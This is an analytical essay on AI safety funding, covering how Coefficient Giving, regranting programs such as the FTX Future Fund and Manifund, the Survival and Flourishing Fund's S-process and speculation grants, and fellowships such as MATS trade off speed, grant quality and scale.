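Scott Alexander, a blogger who has judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that grants needed so much staff time. He thought five groups could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous behavior or abilities in AI systems; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He added that the fund directs millions of dollars on the advice of people it hires for a month or two. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't.

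Another commenter pointed out that almost all of the five had already received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organization might still lack money.

One possible reason for a funding gap is that the organization wants funders other than Coefficient Giving. More grantmakers at Coefficient Giving wouldn't close such a gap, though more at other funders might. Coefficient Giving could identify these cases by asking the organization whether it would accept a larger grant.

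Another possibility is that the organization could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the funder's bar. In that case, the funder has already made its decision and doesn't need more staff. Alexander claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm, so he and Muehlhauser could both be right.

Muehlhauser's third reason is that an organization may find new uses for money soon after receiving a grant, and his staff can't check every such claim every few months. This shortage of time is real, but a funder should be able to reduce it easily for grantees it already knows. It can make a larger initial award and attach conditions to part of it, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. It can also fund a grantee again quickly. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, less than a year before Coefficient Giving announced the grant of more than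 $70 million.

The last reason, that an organization is in the queue for a renewal or expansion, supports Muehlhauser's argument most directly, since hiring grantmakers should shorten the queue. Without knowing how many gaps fall under each reason, outsiders can't say how much of Alexander's $50 million was waiting for a grantmaker.

Muehlhauser also thought some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices might look worse to someone with more time and private information. If so, he could improve those choices without hiring anyone by sharing what he knew, as a commenter suggested. Coefficient Giving may have learned some of this from grantees in confidence, but it could still tell the fund which organizations were merely waiting in its own queue.

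### Many applicants, few hires

Coefficient Giving advertised more than ten jobs in spring 2026 and extended the deadline by a week because it had too few applications. According to a rejection email that a commenter later posted, over 1,500 people had applied. That could be as many as 150 applicants per job, although it doesn't show how many of them could do the work.

Muehlhauser said hiring rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned because Coefficient Giving would not hire anyone below its standard. It held to that standard partly because managers had little time to train weaker recruits. Critics asked why the funder didn't hire more managers, or accept slightly weaker candidates rather than leave millions of dollars unspent.

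Hazell thought experienced people who could manage others were much harder to find than bright young generalists. He said funders are cautious about hiring because a busy manager can't check a grantmaker's judgment of a person or project as easily as they can review a researcher's paper before it is published. He still thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

Some of the scarcity therefore comes from the funder's own choices. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after university, all of whom moved a lot of money within 18 months. Their record suggests the funder could train more beginners if it had people to supervise them. One commenter proposed letting many people make very small grants, which would show the funder how well they chose, and then giving the best of them larger budgets.

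### What faster approval gave up

The other remedy is to spend less time on each grant. Under the standard procedure in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator often wrote an early summary for a senior colleague, then spent one to three months studying the proposal. Complex or multi-year grants usually took four to six months. The investigator's manager and senior leadership then decided, generally within a week or two. Renewals could skip the early summary, and some senior staff could spend small budgets without the usual approval.

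In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its grant investigations and required fewer people to approve each grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It also made larger grants, which move more money per decision.

The first grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute was approved in 12 days, whereas the standard procedure would have taken at least five weeks. In 2024, the median American nonprofit waited another 22 days after approval for its money, and the median foreign university waited 76, so some recipients may now wait longer for payment than for a decision.

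Coefficient Giving has not said exactly which steps it removed. The clearest loss is review by senior leaders who had no part in the investigation. Shorter investigations may also leave less time to speak to an applicant's former colleagues or to neutral experts. 80,000 Hours recommends these conversations because applicants have reasons to present themselves favorably.

Tsimerman's Fields Medal settled any doubt about his mathematical ability, but not about his ability to run an institute. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Tsimerman is its scientific director and has taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. A careful funder would ask how much time he has for the institute, who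 manages it from day to day and how it will stay independent of OpenAI. Coefficient Giving may have asked all this within 12 days, since even a short investigation can cover the main risks.

How much harm it does to remove a reviewer depends on how often that reviewer rejected or improved proposals. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approved were later funded, but that figure covers only the legal and administrative stage after the main decision. It hasn't published how often senior leaders rejected proposals. If they rarely did, the change saves time and does little harm.

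More mistakes can be worth accepting if grantmakers also make many more good grants. Suppose a grantmaker approves ten grants a year, nine good and one bad. With less checking, the same person approves 20, 16 good and four bad. This adds seven good grants and three bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the money, the change is worthwhile if an average bad grant does less than about 2.3 (7 ÷ 3) times as much harm as an average good grant does good.

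Bad grants in AI safety can cause harm as well as waste money. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted supporting advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. Funders therefore take less risk by reducing checks on a familiar research group than on a new political campaign. In June 2026, Hazell had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

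It is too early to judge the results. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose sharply in 2026, which fits the view that its old procedures had held back spending. But its grants also became larger, and it began to expect that transformative AI might arrive sooner. These changes could have raised spending even under the old procedures. The number of grants each investigator completed would measure speed better than total dollars, because the $160 million for Resolution required only one approval.

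Hemmadi reported the launch of Tsimerman's institute on September 8, 2026. The institute's first useful result will be the number of visiting mathematicians who continue to work on AI safety after returning to their universities.

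## Regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds

A funder short of grantmakers can also let people outside its staff choose grants. It can give individuals their own budgets, let one trusted person pay an applicant before a slower review ends, or put money into a pool that another team runs. These channels mostly make smaller grants than large foundations do. In 2025 the average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund ($6 million across 234 grants), $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($35 million across 89) and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving ($400 million across 226). Manifund's figure covers all giving through its site, including grants that regrantors did not choose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure covers several causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 7% of the funding to biosecurity.

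### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, opened at the end of February 2022. Coinspeaker's *FTX Future Fund* (2022) reported that the fund's grants could reach $1 billion. The fund's staff wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly, and regranting was one of the main ones.

FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) offered part-time grantmakers budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, which expired after about six months. The fund looked for people who knew of projects it would miss, and favored those without easy access to other money. The program began with 21 people. By early April it had more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets of $100,000, and over 60 others who could recommend grants but had no budget.

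A regrantor found a project, dealt with the recipient and judged the project's merits. The fund's staff then checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, usually within 72 hours, and arranged payment. They were less likely to approve money for organizations that other funders already knew well. Regrantors earned fees based on the volume and quality of their grants, including whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. The fund kept its list of regrantors private, which protected them from lobbying but prevented outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest.

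By mid-June, less than four months after opening, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Who chose the grants | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | $185,000 |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27M | $391,000 |
| Staff, from projects they already knew | 25 | $73M | $2.9M |

The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund supported 4% of them. Staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected and that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for their time. They were more hopeful about regranting and planned to review the regranting trial systematically when it ended in the autumn.

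FTX collapsed before such a review appeared. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Anyone who had left a job or hired staff because of one of those commitments now had to find other funding.

Recipients who had already been paid also risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law can allow an insolvent company's estate to recover payments from the previous two years if the company got nothing of similar value in return, and a donor usually gets nothing. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within that period. Effective Ventures, the charity that owned Wytham Abbey, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A recipient that had hired quickly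 and spent its grant was therefore at greater financial risk than one that still had the money.

FTX collapsed because its founder had misused customers' money, so its collapse is not evidence that regrantors chose badly. But it shows that quick payment does not protect grantees if the donor's money turns out to belong to someone else.

### Manifund's public version

Manifund credits the Future Fund with pioneering regranting and has run its own program since 2023. It publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons for each grant. When it announced its 2025 program, Manifund had raised $2.25 million and named ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000 to give (Manifund 2025). It said money could reach a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. Manifund hasn't published the average time, so it is unclear how often grants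 arrive that quickly.

Manifund relies on disclosure to handle conflicts of interest. In one comment on Manifund, Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, listed his roles at other organizations and said that limiting his conflict was one reason he was funding only part of a project. Publicity may also make regrantors more careful. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes how the fear of looking foolish in front of professional peers led one regrantor to question his decisions more closely.

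Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to a publication his own center was starting, a conflict of interest that was disclosed. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who valued Hendrycks's own work could have given to the center directly.

Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, reviewed six regrants and called the results low-confidence.

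| Recipient | Amount | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a new research group | $143,200 | Good: the first money it received, which let it start months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $37,000 | Good: filled a gap that other donors avoided |
| A survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Good: quick, and helped attract other donors |
| Center for AI Safety's publication | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor's own organization |
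| Epoch AI's planned benchmark | $200,000 | Poor fit: confidential, and Epoch had other funders |
| SaferAI, a policy group | $100,000 | Poor fit: its leaders might be expanding it too fast |

The three poor fits cost $550,000, nearly three times as much as the three favorites. Hendrycks disputed his project's inclusion because it had launched only two weeks earlier. SaferAI's regrantor defended his choice, pointing out that the group couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

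Richardson objected mostly to the size of grants and to funding recipients that could raise money elsewhere, and less to haste. The Timaeus grant was quick but well informed, since its largest contributor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the group's founder. That kind of relationship gives a regrantor information that a foundation lacks, but it also creates a risk of favoritism.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) makes a much larger claim for the Timaeus grant. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that the early grant, if treated as an investment, grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of all its regranting to date. This calculation is based on what a later funder was willing to pay, so it doesn't measure what the research achieved. Richardson also thought Timaeus would probably have raised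 its next funding round without Manifund, so the more certain benefit is the few months it gained.

Some smaller grants may have made more difference. One regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by Rob Long, who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million. But Manifund picked these examples because they succeeded, and nobody appears to have evaluated a random sample of its regrants.

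### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its main grants through the S-process, short for "simulation". The fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the design to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. Evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. Tallinn, the main donor, makes similar estimates for the recommenders, and these estimates determine how much money each can direct. The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving some of that recommender's money to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most, given what everyone has contributed so far.

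Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $200,000 to divide between a lab and an institute, in steps of $100,000. They rate the value of each dollar, with 1.0 as the best possible use.

| Money to the applicant | Ana: lab | Ana: institute | Ben: lab | Ben: institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second $100,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third $100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

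1. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the lab, which she rates at 1.0.
2. Ben also likes the lab best, but it already has its first $100,000. He rates its second at 0.4 and the institute's first at 0.7, so his money goes to the institute.
3. Ana rates the lab's second $100,000 at 0.6 and the institute's second at 0.3, so the lab gets her remaining money.
4. Ben rates the lab's third $100,000 at 0.1 and the institute's second at 0.5, so the institute gets his.

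Each applicant receives $200,000. If Ana and Ben had decided separately, the lab would have received $300,000 and the institute $100,000, a split both consider worse. The result here is the same if Ben goes first, although he then pays for part of the lab's grant. An evaluator could try to save money by underrating an applicant that others are likely to support. Zvi, who has been a recommender four times, thinks some gaming is possible but would be obvious to the others (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

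An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not need support from a majority of recommenders. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 97% of it from the three recommenders on a track about AI and freedom. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of the six recommenders on the main track, lead that institute. Recommenders cannot fund groups with which they have a conflict of interest, but other recommenders can.

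That round recommended $34.33 million, well above the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The total included $9.71 million in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only if they raised money from other donors, so the fund could end up paying less than it announced.

### Paying before the main round

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant round takes six to eight months, too long for an applicant whose salary runs out next month. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes a faster route, in which about 40 "Speculators" share a budget of roughly $20 million and any one of them can approve a grant alone. Approval can come a week after the request, but there is no deadline for a decision. In its 2026 guidance, SFF says most organizations receive the money within a month of approval.

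This money counts as an advance on the applicant's grant from the main round. An applicant that receives $50,000 early and is then recommended for $200,000 gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

The evaluators also grade the grant, and the grade determines how much the Speculator can give next:

new budget = old budget − grant + (assessed value × multiplier)

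The multiplier is the sum Tallinn sets aside for refilling budgets, divided by the assessed value of all the speculation grants. In the fund's example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, which the evaluators judge to be as valuable as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round. With a multiplier of 3, the Speculator's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. No money goes to the Speculator personally, and Speculators who are also recommenders have no say in grading their own grants.

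This rewards people for finding good projects early, but also for guessing what the evaluators will like, which could discourage unusual grants. At a multiplier of 3, though, the Speculator recovers the cost of a grant if it is at least a third as valuable per dollar as the best use of the money.

Speculation grants provide money quickly, but they are also the only way for applicants to guarantee consideration in the main round. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. More than half of the speculation grants listed in the 2025 results were for $40,000 or less, often a small fraction of the final recommendation, so many probably served mainly to get the applicant considered.

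The 2025 results allow a rough check on whether quick decisions were worse. The fund had paid about $6.74 million early, and $0.59 million of that, or 9%, exceeded what the main round's evaluators later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, one of the seven recipients of this excess, had received $235,000, but the evaluators recommended $85,000. The evaluators therefore endorsed most of the early spending, but this comparison is too favorable to the quick decisions. Those seven recipients account for the whole $0.59 million, so the figure seems to leave out early grants to applicants for whom the evaluators recommended nothing. The evaluators also knew which applicants already had a Speculator's support.

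### Pooled funds, old and new

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and pooled donations for grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000. A team of fund managers, many of them part-time, chose the grants. The 123 grants missing from its database averaged about $40,000.

A grant of that size can take nearly as much checking as a larger one, and the fund struggled to keep up. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report, its managers said that more grants and limited time had forced them to write shorter explanations. By mid-2026, it had not published a payout report for a long time, and applicants faced possible delays while it reorganized. The fund closed that August. Delays are particularly hard on individuals, who often have no savings or other grants to cover a few months' work.

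JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has several donors but only one full-time employee. One person can decide faster than a committee, but donors depend heavily on that person's judgment. The fund hasn't published its decision times or the number of grants it has made. Some of its money goes through a slower process. It contributed to the Alignment Project, for which UK AISI received over 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and announced 60 grantees.

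BlueDot Impact began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. After awarding about $400,000, it said it planned to increase that tenfold. It is now on course to exceed that plan, but its grantmaking record is still short.

Lightcone Commons, also new in 2026, lets funders use an S-process without setting up a foundation. Its founder plans to run a round every three months (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders rank the projects and evaluators they want to support, and split the cost of shared choices in proportion to their budgets. If one funder with $1 million and another with $3 million both want to give a project $100,000, the first pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges 3%.

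Applicants who meet a deadline should hear back in two months, while those who just miss it wait about five. For urgent cases, funders can give individuals budgets to make grants immediately. If the next round supports the same project, it repays the grant. Lightcone organized a similar program, Lightspeed Grants, to which the Survival and Flourishing Fund attributed $9.62 million of its $21.29 million total in an earlier round.

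Habryka dropped several of the older fund's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get full consideration, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about. Funders can withdraw until they approve the final allocation, then have two months to pay. Habryka will bar any who don't. This should prevent the long, unfunded promises that FTX's grantees held, though grantees still can't force a donor to pay. Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. That protects unpopular ideas, but it also lets one mistaken funder support a harmful project that everyone else would reject, whereas the Future Fund's staff could turn such a grant down.

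### Speed, quality and scale

| Channel | Stated timing | Average grant | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund regrants | Staff check, usually within 72 hours | $185,000 | $31M by mid-June 2022 |
| Manifund | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | $26,000 | $6M in 2025 |
| SFF speculation grants | A week or more to decide; most paid within a month of approval | About $94,000 | $7.7M in the 2025 results |
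| SFF main round | 6–8 months | $390,000 | $35M in 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 months from deadline to decision, then about a month to payment | Not yet known | $15M–25M originally forecast for first round |

Most of these times are promises or descriptions of usual practice. They also start at different points, and Manifund's may leave out weeks that a regrantor spent considering a project.

The evidence that speed lowered quality is weak. Quick grants seem to have worked best when they were small, went to new projects and came from someone who knew the recipient's work. They seem to have added less when a single regrantor gave a large sum to an organization already visible to other funders. Slow review also has failings. Zvi reports that recommenders in the 2026 round were supposed to spend about 30 hours on over 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer, sometimes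 several times as long, and still found the process "under a lot of strain".

Regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds may be less able to handle large sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor together expect to give less than a tenth of the 2026 total from the main AI safety funders. Some of that money is counted twice, since the Long-Term Future Fund was to put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round.

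Manifund argues that regranting can grow faster than a foundation because finding another regrantor is easier than hiring and managing another employee. The Future Fund's rapid recruitment supports this. But 11 of the Future Fund's 168 regrants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million total, while the 110 smallest came to $2 million. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, or about $154,000 each, so it would need about 650 regrantors to give away $100 million at that rate. Manifund's current target is $5 million. *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists people Manifund hopes to recruit, many of whom had not yet said whether they were interested.

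New channels also tend to rely on the same people. Zvi is a Speculator and evaluates grants for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. *Find funding fast* reports that a new public directory of AI safety projects recruited three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. More channels give an applicant more chances, but they add less independent judgment than they would if each had its own evaluators.

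The S-process can handle much more money than regranting because its software works the same way for any budget. Lightcone Commons would distribute $60 million to $100 million a year if every quarterly round gave out as much as originally forecast for the first. Zvi would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more than the round had available. Extra money could therefore fund larger grants to organizations the evaluators already know. Someone still has to spend time evaluating small, unfamiliar projects, and the successful ones soon need more money than a regrantor can give, as Timaeus did.

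## Fellowships as the route from grants to AI safety researchers

Timaeus's founders included alumni of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, around 10% of the program's alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup. MATS is the best documented of the programs that donors fund to train AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on such programs, and *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 people, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff, and its biggest grantees include MATS and BlueDot Impact.

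### From a first course to a job

A newcomer can start with one of BlueDot's introductory courses, which explain the main arguments and research areas. People who want to do technical work may then go to ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, to learn the engineering needed for experiments on AI models. Open Philanthropy supported ARENA with $223,569 through the AI company Conjecture. At MATS, fellows carry out a research project with a mentor. The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to employment. Its fellows work with Anthropic's researchers for four months, and Anthropic gives each of them about $15,000 a month for computing. In policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a fellowship that serves much the same purpose as MATS.

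Few people take all these steps in order. A rough count of 647 people in nine advanced fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, found that 12% had done another fellowship before and 11% did another afterward. Only seven people had moved directly between ARENA and MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Bergal's examples, paused a doctorate in machine learning to attend MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. About a fifth of the 647 took more than one fellowship, so adding together the number of alumni from each program counts some people more than once.

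The last part of the route, from applying for a fellowship to finishing it, takes about a year. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 cohort closed on September 6, 2026, and the program begins on January 19, 2027. A fellow who stays for a six-month extension will probably finish around October 2027, 13 months after applications closed.

### How MATS grew

Berger has described MATS as a grantee that did not look impressive at first. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to the project that became MATS, which was then a side project of some students connected with Stanford. They wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

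| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | 5 | Not stated | Not known |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The 2025 numbers come from Longterm Wiki and the 2026 numbers from MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS made offers to 5.5% of the about 2,200 people who applied for the summer 2026 cohort, in line with the 4% to 7% that Berger gives for recent cohorts. MATS used to run two cohorts a year. It added a third in September 2026, along with new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organizations, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

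MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied roughly 65% of the 2024 donations and 96% of the 2025 donations. Donations more than tripled in a year, while the summer cohort grew by 22% between 2025 and 2026. Some of the extra money funds the third cohort, and each fellow also costs more. In summer 2026 a fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The winter 2027 fellows will get $19,200 and $24,000, which is 60% more in total.

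MATS did not spend all of its 2024 income that year. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, which summarizes the organization's tax filing, lists revenue of $6.3 million and an operating budget of $2.9 million. Two donations worth $1.2 million arrived in the last five days of the year, so a large balance was unavoidable. The filing also omits some of the program's costs, because in May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a $2.4 million grant for MATS to a separate charity, AI Safety Support. Dividing $2.9 million by the number of fellows would therefore greatly understate the cost per fellow.

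### What alumni do afterward

Berger reports that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS's application page now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026, without a sample size or a method. Placement may have become harder as cohorts grew, or MATS may have changed its definition.

The older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), is easier to examine. In early to mid-2024, 72 people responded, 46% of the alumni of the first four cohorts. Of these, 78% said they were working on AI alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing research independently. Independent researchers may be doing good work, but they often depend on another grant.

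Non-response could change the estimate even more. If none of the 54% who didn't answer worked in AI safety, the overall share would be 36% (46% × 78%). That is surely too low, since some people ignore surveys because they are busy. If non-respondents entered the field at half the rate of respondents, the overall share would be 57%.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, a response rate of about 28% if it invited all 446 people who had taken part by then. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to respond. Its table shows 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort working at an AI safety organization, but its summary gives a range of 50% to over 80%. For one cohort, all 15 respondents appear under safety organizations and 87% appear under frontier AI labs, so either the categories overlap or the figures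 contain an error.

The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), but a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) together had 75. Better skills make a person more useful to the field, while a stronger résumé may only help one qualified applicant beat another, though it can also help employers find good people faster.

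Other evaluations have different weaknesses. *Applying to MATS* reports that fellows in a recent cohort rated the program 9.4 out of 10 on average, which measures satisfaction. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have joined its fellowship since early 2025, that over 65% of fellows have published work from it, and that over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Publication is a useful measure because outsiders can read the papers, but it doesn't show what the fellows would have done otherwise.

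In 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most affected their careers. When they named their top four influences without prompting, 60% included a program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, while six people named MATS, which was then small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey to argue that the field would have grown much less without such programs, though it also credits the surge of interest in AI that followed large language models. The survey is decent evidence that the programs affected people who stayed, but it can't show how many others attended a course and left, because the team didn't ask them.

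### Counting the researchers a fellowship adds

A simple formula separates a program's placement rate from its effect:

researchers added = fellows × share who enter AI safety × share of those who would not have entered anyway

Nobody has measured the last share well. One former GovAI fellow told Bergal that he would probably have entered AI governance eventually, but that the fellowship and a career grant had made him useful much sooner. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend, though they still needed somebody to offer the mentorship. Kidd, MATS's co-director, argues that many rejected applicants are very capable and have no better option than working alone. If so, extra places are valuable, because the next applicant on the list is nearly as good as the last one admitted.

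The published cost per fellow also varies. In late 2024 Kidd said that MATS could add scholars at $35,000 each, close to what Open Philanthropy had paid for a place in the part-time Emerging Leaders program. That figure is now out of date, since the stipend and computing budget alone come to $43,200 for winter 2027. The $35,000 probably also excluded some later costs. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.3 million for fellows from one cohort to continue their projects, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. Dividing MATS's 2025 donations by about 200 fellows gives a deliberately high estimate of $105,000 each. The real cost was probably lower, since some of that money presumably paid for 2026.

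The table applies both costs to a cohort of 120. The 70% and 20% are assumptions.

| | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Share who enter AI safety | 80% | 57% |
| Share of those who would not have entered anyway | 70% | 20% |
| Researchers added | 67 | 14 |
| Cost per added researcher, at $35,000 a place | $62,500 | $307,000 |
| Cost per added researcher, at $105,000 a place | $187,500 | $921,000 |

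The highest estimate is about 15 times the lowest. The assumption about who would have entered the field anyway accounts for a factor of 3.5, the cost of a place for a factor of 3, and the placement rate for only 1.4. Programs publicize the placement rate, but knowing it precisely would do little to narrow the range.

MATS could estimate the missing share by comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, a test that would also have suited the Emerging Leaders fellowship. It already has the names of such applicants, because it put those just below the cutoff on a waiting list in summer 2026. No such comparison appears to be public.

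The formula doesn't count the benefit of bringing people into the field sooner. In the cautious case, 68 fellows enter the field, and about 55 of them would have done so anyway. If MATS brought each of those 55 in six months earlier, it would add about 27 years of research. This may matter a lot if the next few years are unusually important.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* raised the same concern about the earliest stages of training. The commenter expected AI to surpass top experts around 2028, which would leave little time for someone now taking a first course. Another replied that few people in AI safety contribute mainly through research, and that able newcomers can use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. The reply is more convincing for policy and communications than for research, where judging whether a result is sound still takes practice. Short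 timelines favor fellowships over introductory courses, since fellows are closer to doing useful work.

### What limits expansion

MATS nearly doubled its mentors between the summers of 2025 and 2026 and ended up with fewer fellows per mentor. These numbers don't fit a severe shortage of mentors, which is the usual explanation for why a fellowship can't double in size. However, some of the new mentors may share a project or have time for only one fellow. MATS also employs research managers, who hold regular check-ins, help with stalled projects and give feedback on plans, so that mentors can concentrate on the research.

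Fellowships take mentors away from their own work, a loss that donors don't bear. If 100 mentors each spent half a day a week on their fellows for 12 weeks, they would use 600 working days, or about two and a half years of full-time research. That seems a good exchange for 67 new researchers and probably still worthwhile for 14. But MATS now asks mentors for this commitment three times a year, and Anthropic's program draws on some of the same senior people.

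A training program also needs employers for its graduates. If MATS admits 120 people three times a year and 75% enter the field, its alumni alone will need about 270 positions a year. As early as 2023, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* acknowledged the complaint that such programs were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. MATS answered in part that some alumni were starting projects that attracted money and hired people. This partly answers the complaint, since about 45 of 446 alumni (10%) became founders and a few successful organizations could employ many others. But new organizations need funding and take time to grow.

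When jobs are scarce, the formula above overstates a program's effect. A fellow who takes a post that another qualified applicant would have filled does not increase the number of people in the field. Repeated fellowships could be a sign that jobs are scarce. In the count of nine programs, 20% of the alumni of ERA, a British fellowship, went on to do another fellowship, compared with 7% for MATS. But some of those ERA alumni may have needed six months of training instead of three.

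Adding junior researchers doesn't relieve a shortage of people who can lead them. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 made this point, and so has Kidd, who said in BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* that the field badly needs "amplifiers", people who can connect technical work with operations. Experienced people outside the field have trouble getting in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on the accounts of 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is small, and it isn't clear how many of the 13 could have led a research team. Even so, a three-month research apprenticeship seems poorly suited to someone who has already managed a department.

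#### People already on their way

Selective programs also tend to admit people who need them least. For the empirical research track in summer 2026, MATS scored applicants with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was related and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants would otherwise score 80 on everything, the one with direct experience gets 80 overall and the one from a distant field gets 64. Applicants were also asked how long they had been involved with AI safety and which courses they had taken, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*

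These methods are sensible for predicting who will do good research in three months but poor for finding people who would otherwise never enter the field. A program that judged itself only by its placement rate would still have good reason to use them. MATS says it looks for people whom the usual routes overlook, and in the count of nine programs, only 15% of its alumni had done another fellowship first. But many of the other 85% may have read about AI safety for years before they applied.

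### Whether grants train staff for AI companies

Critics worry that fellowships supply AI companies with people who then make AI more powerful. Some alumni do this. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* mentions three from the early cohorts who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of text. The third, a borderline case, worked at an incubator with safety-minded startups.

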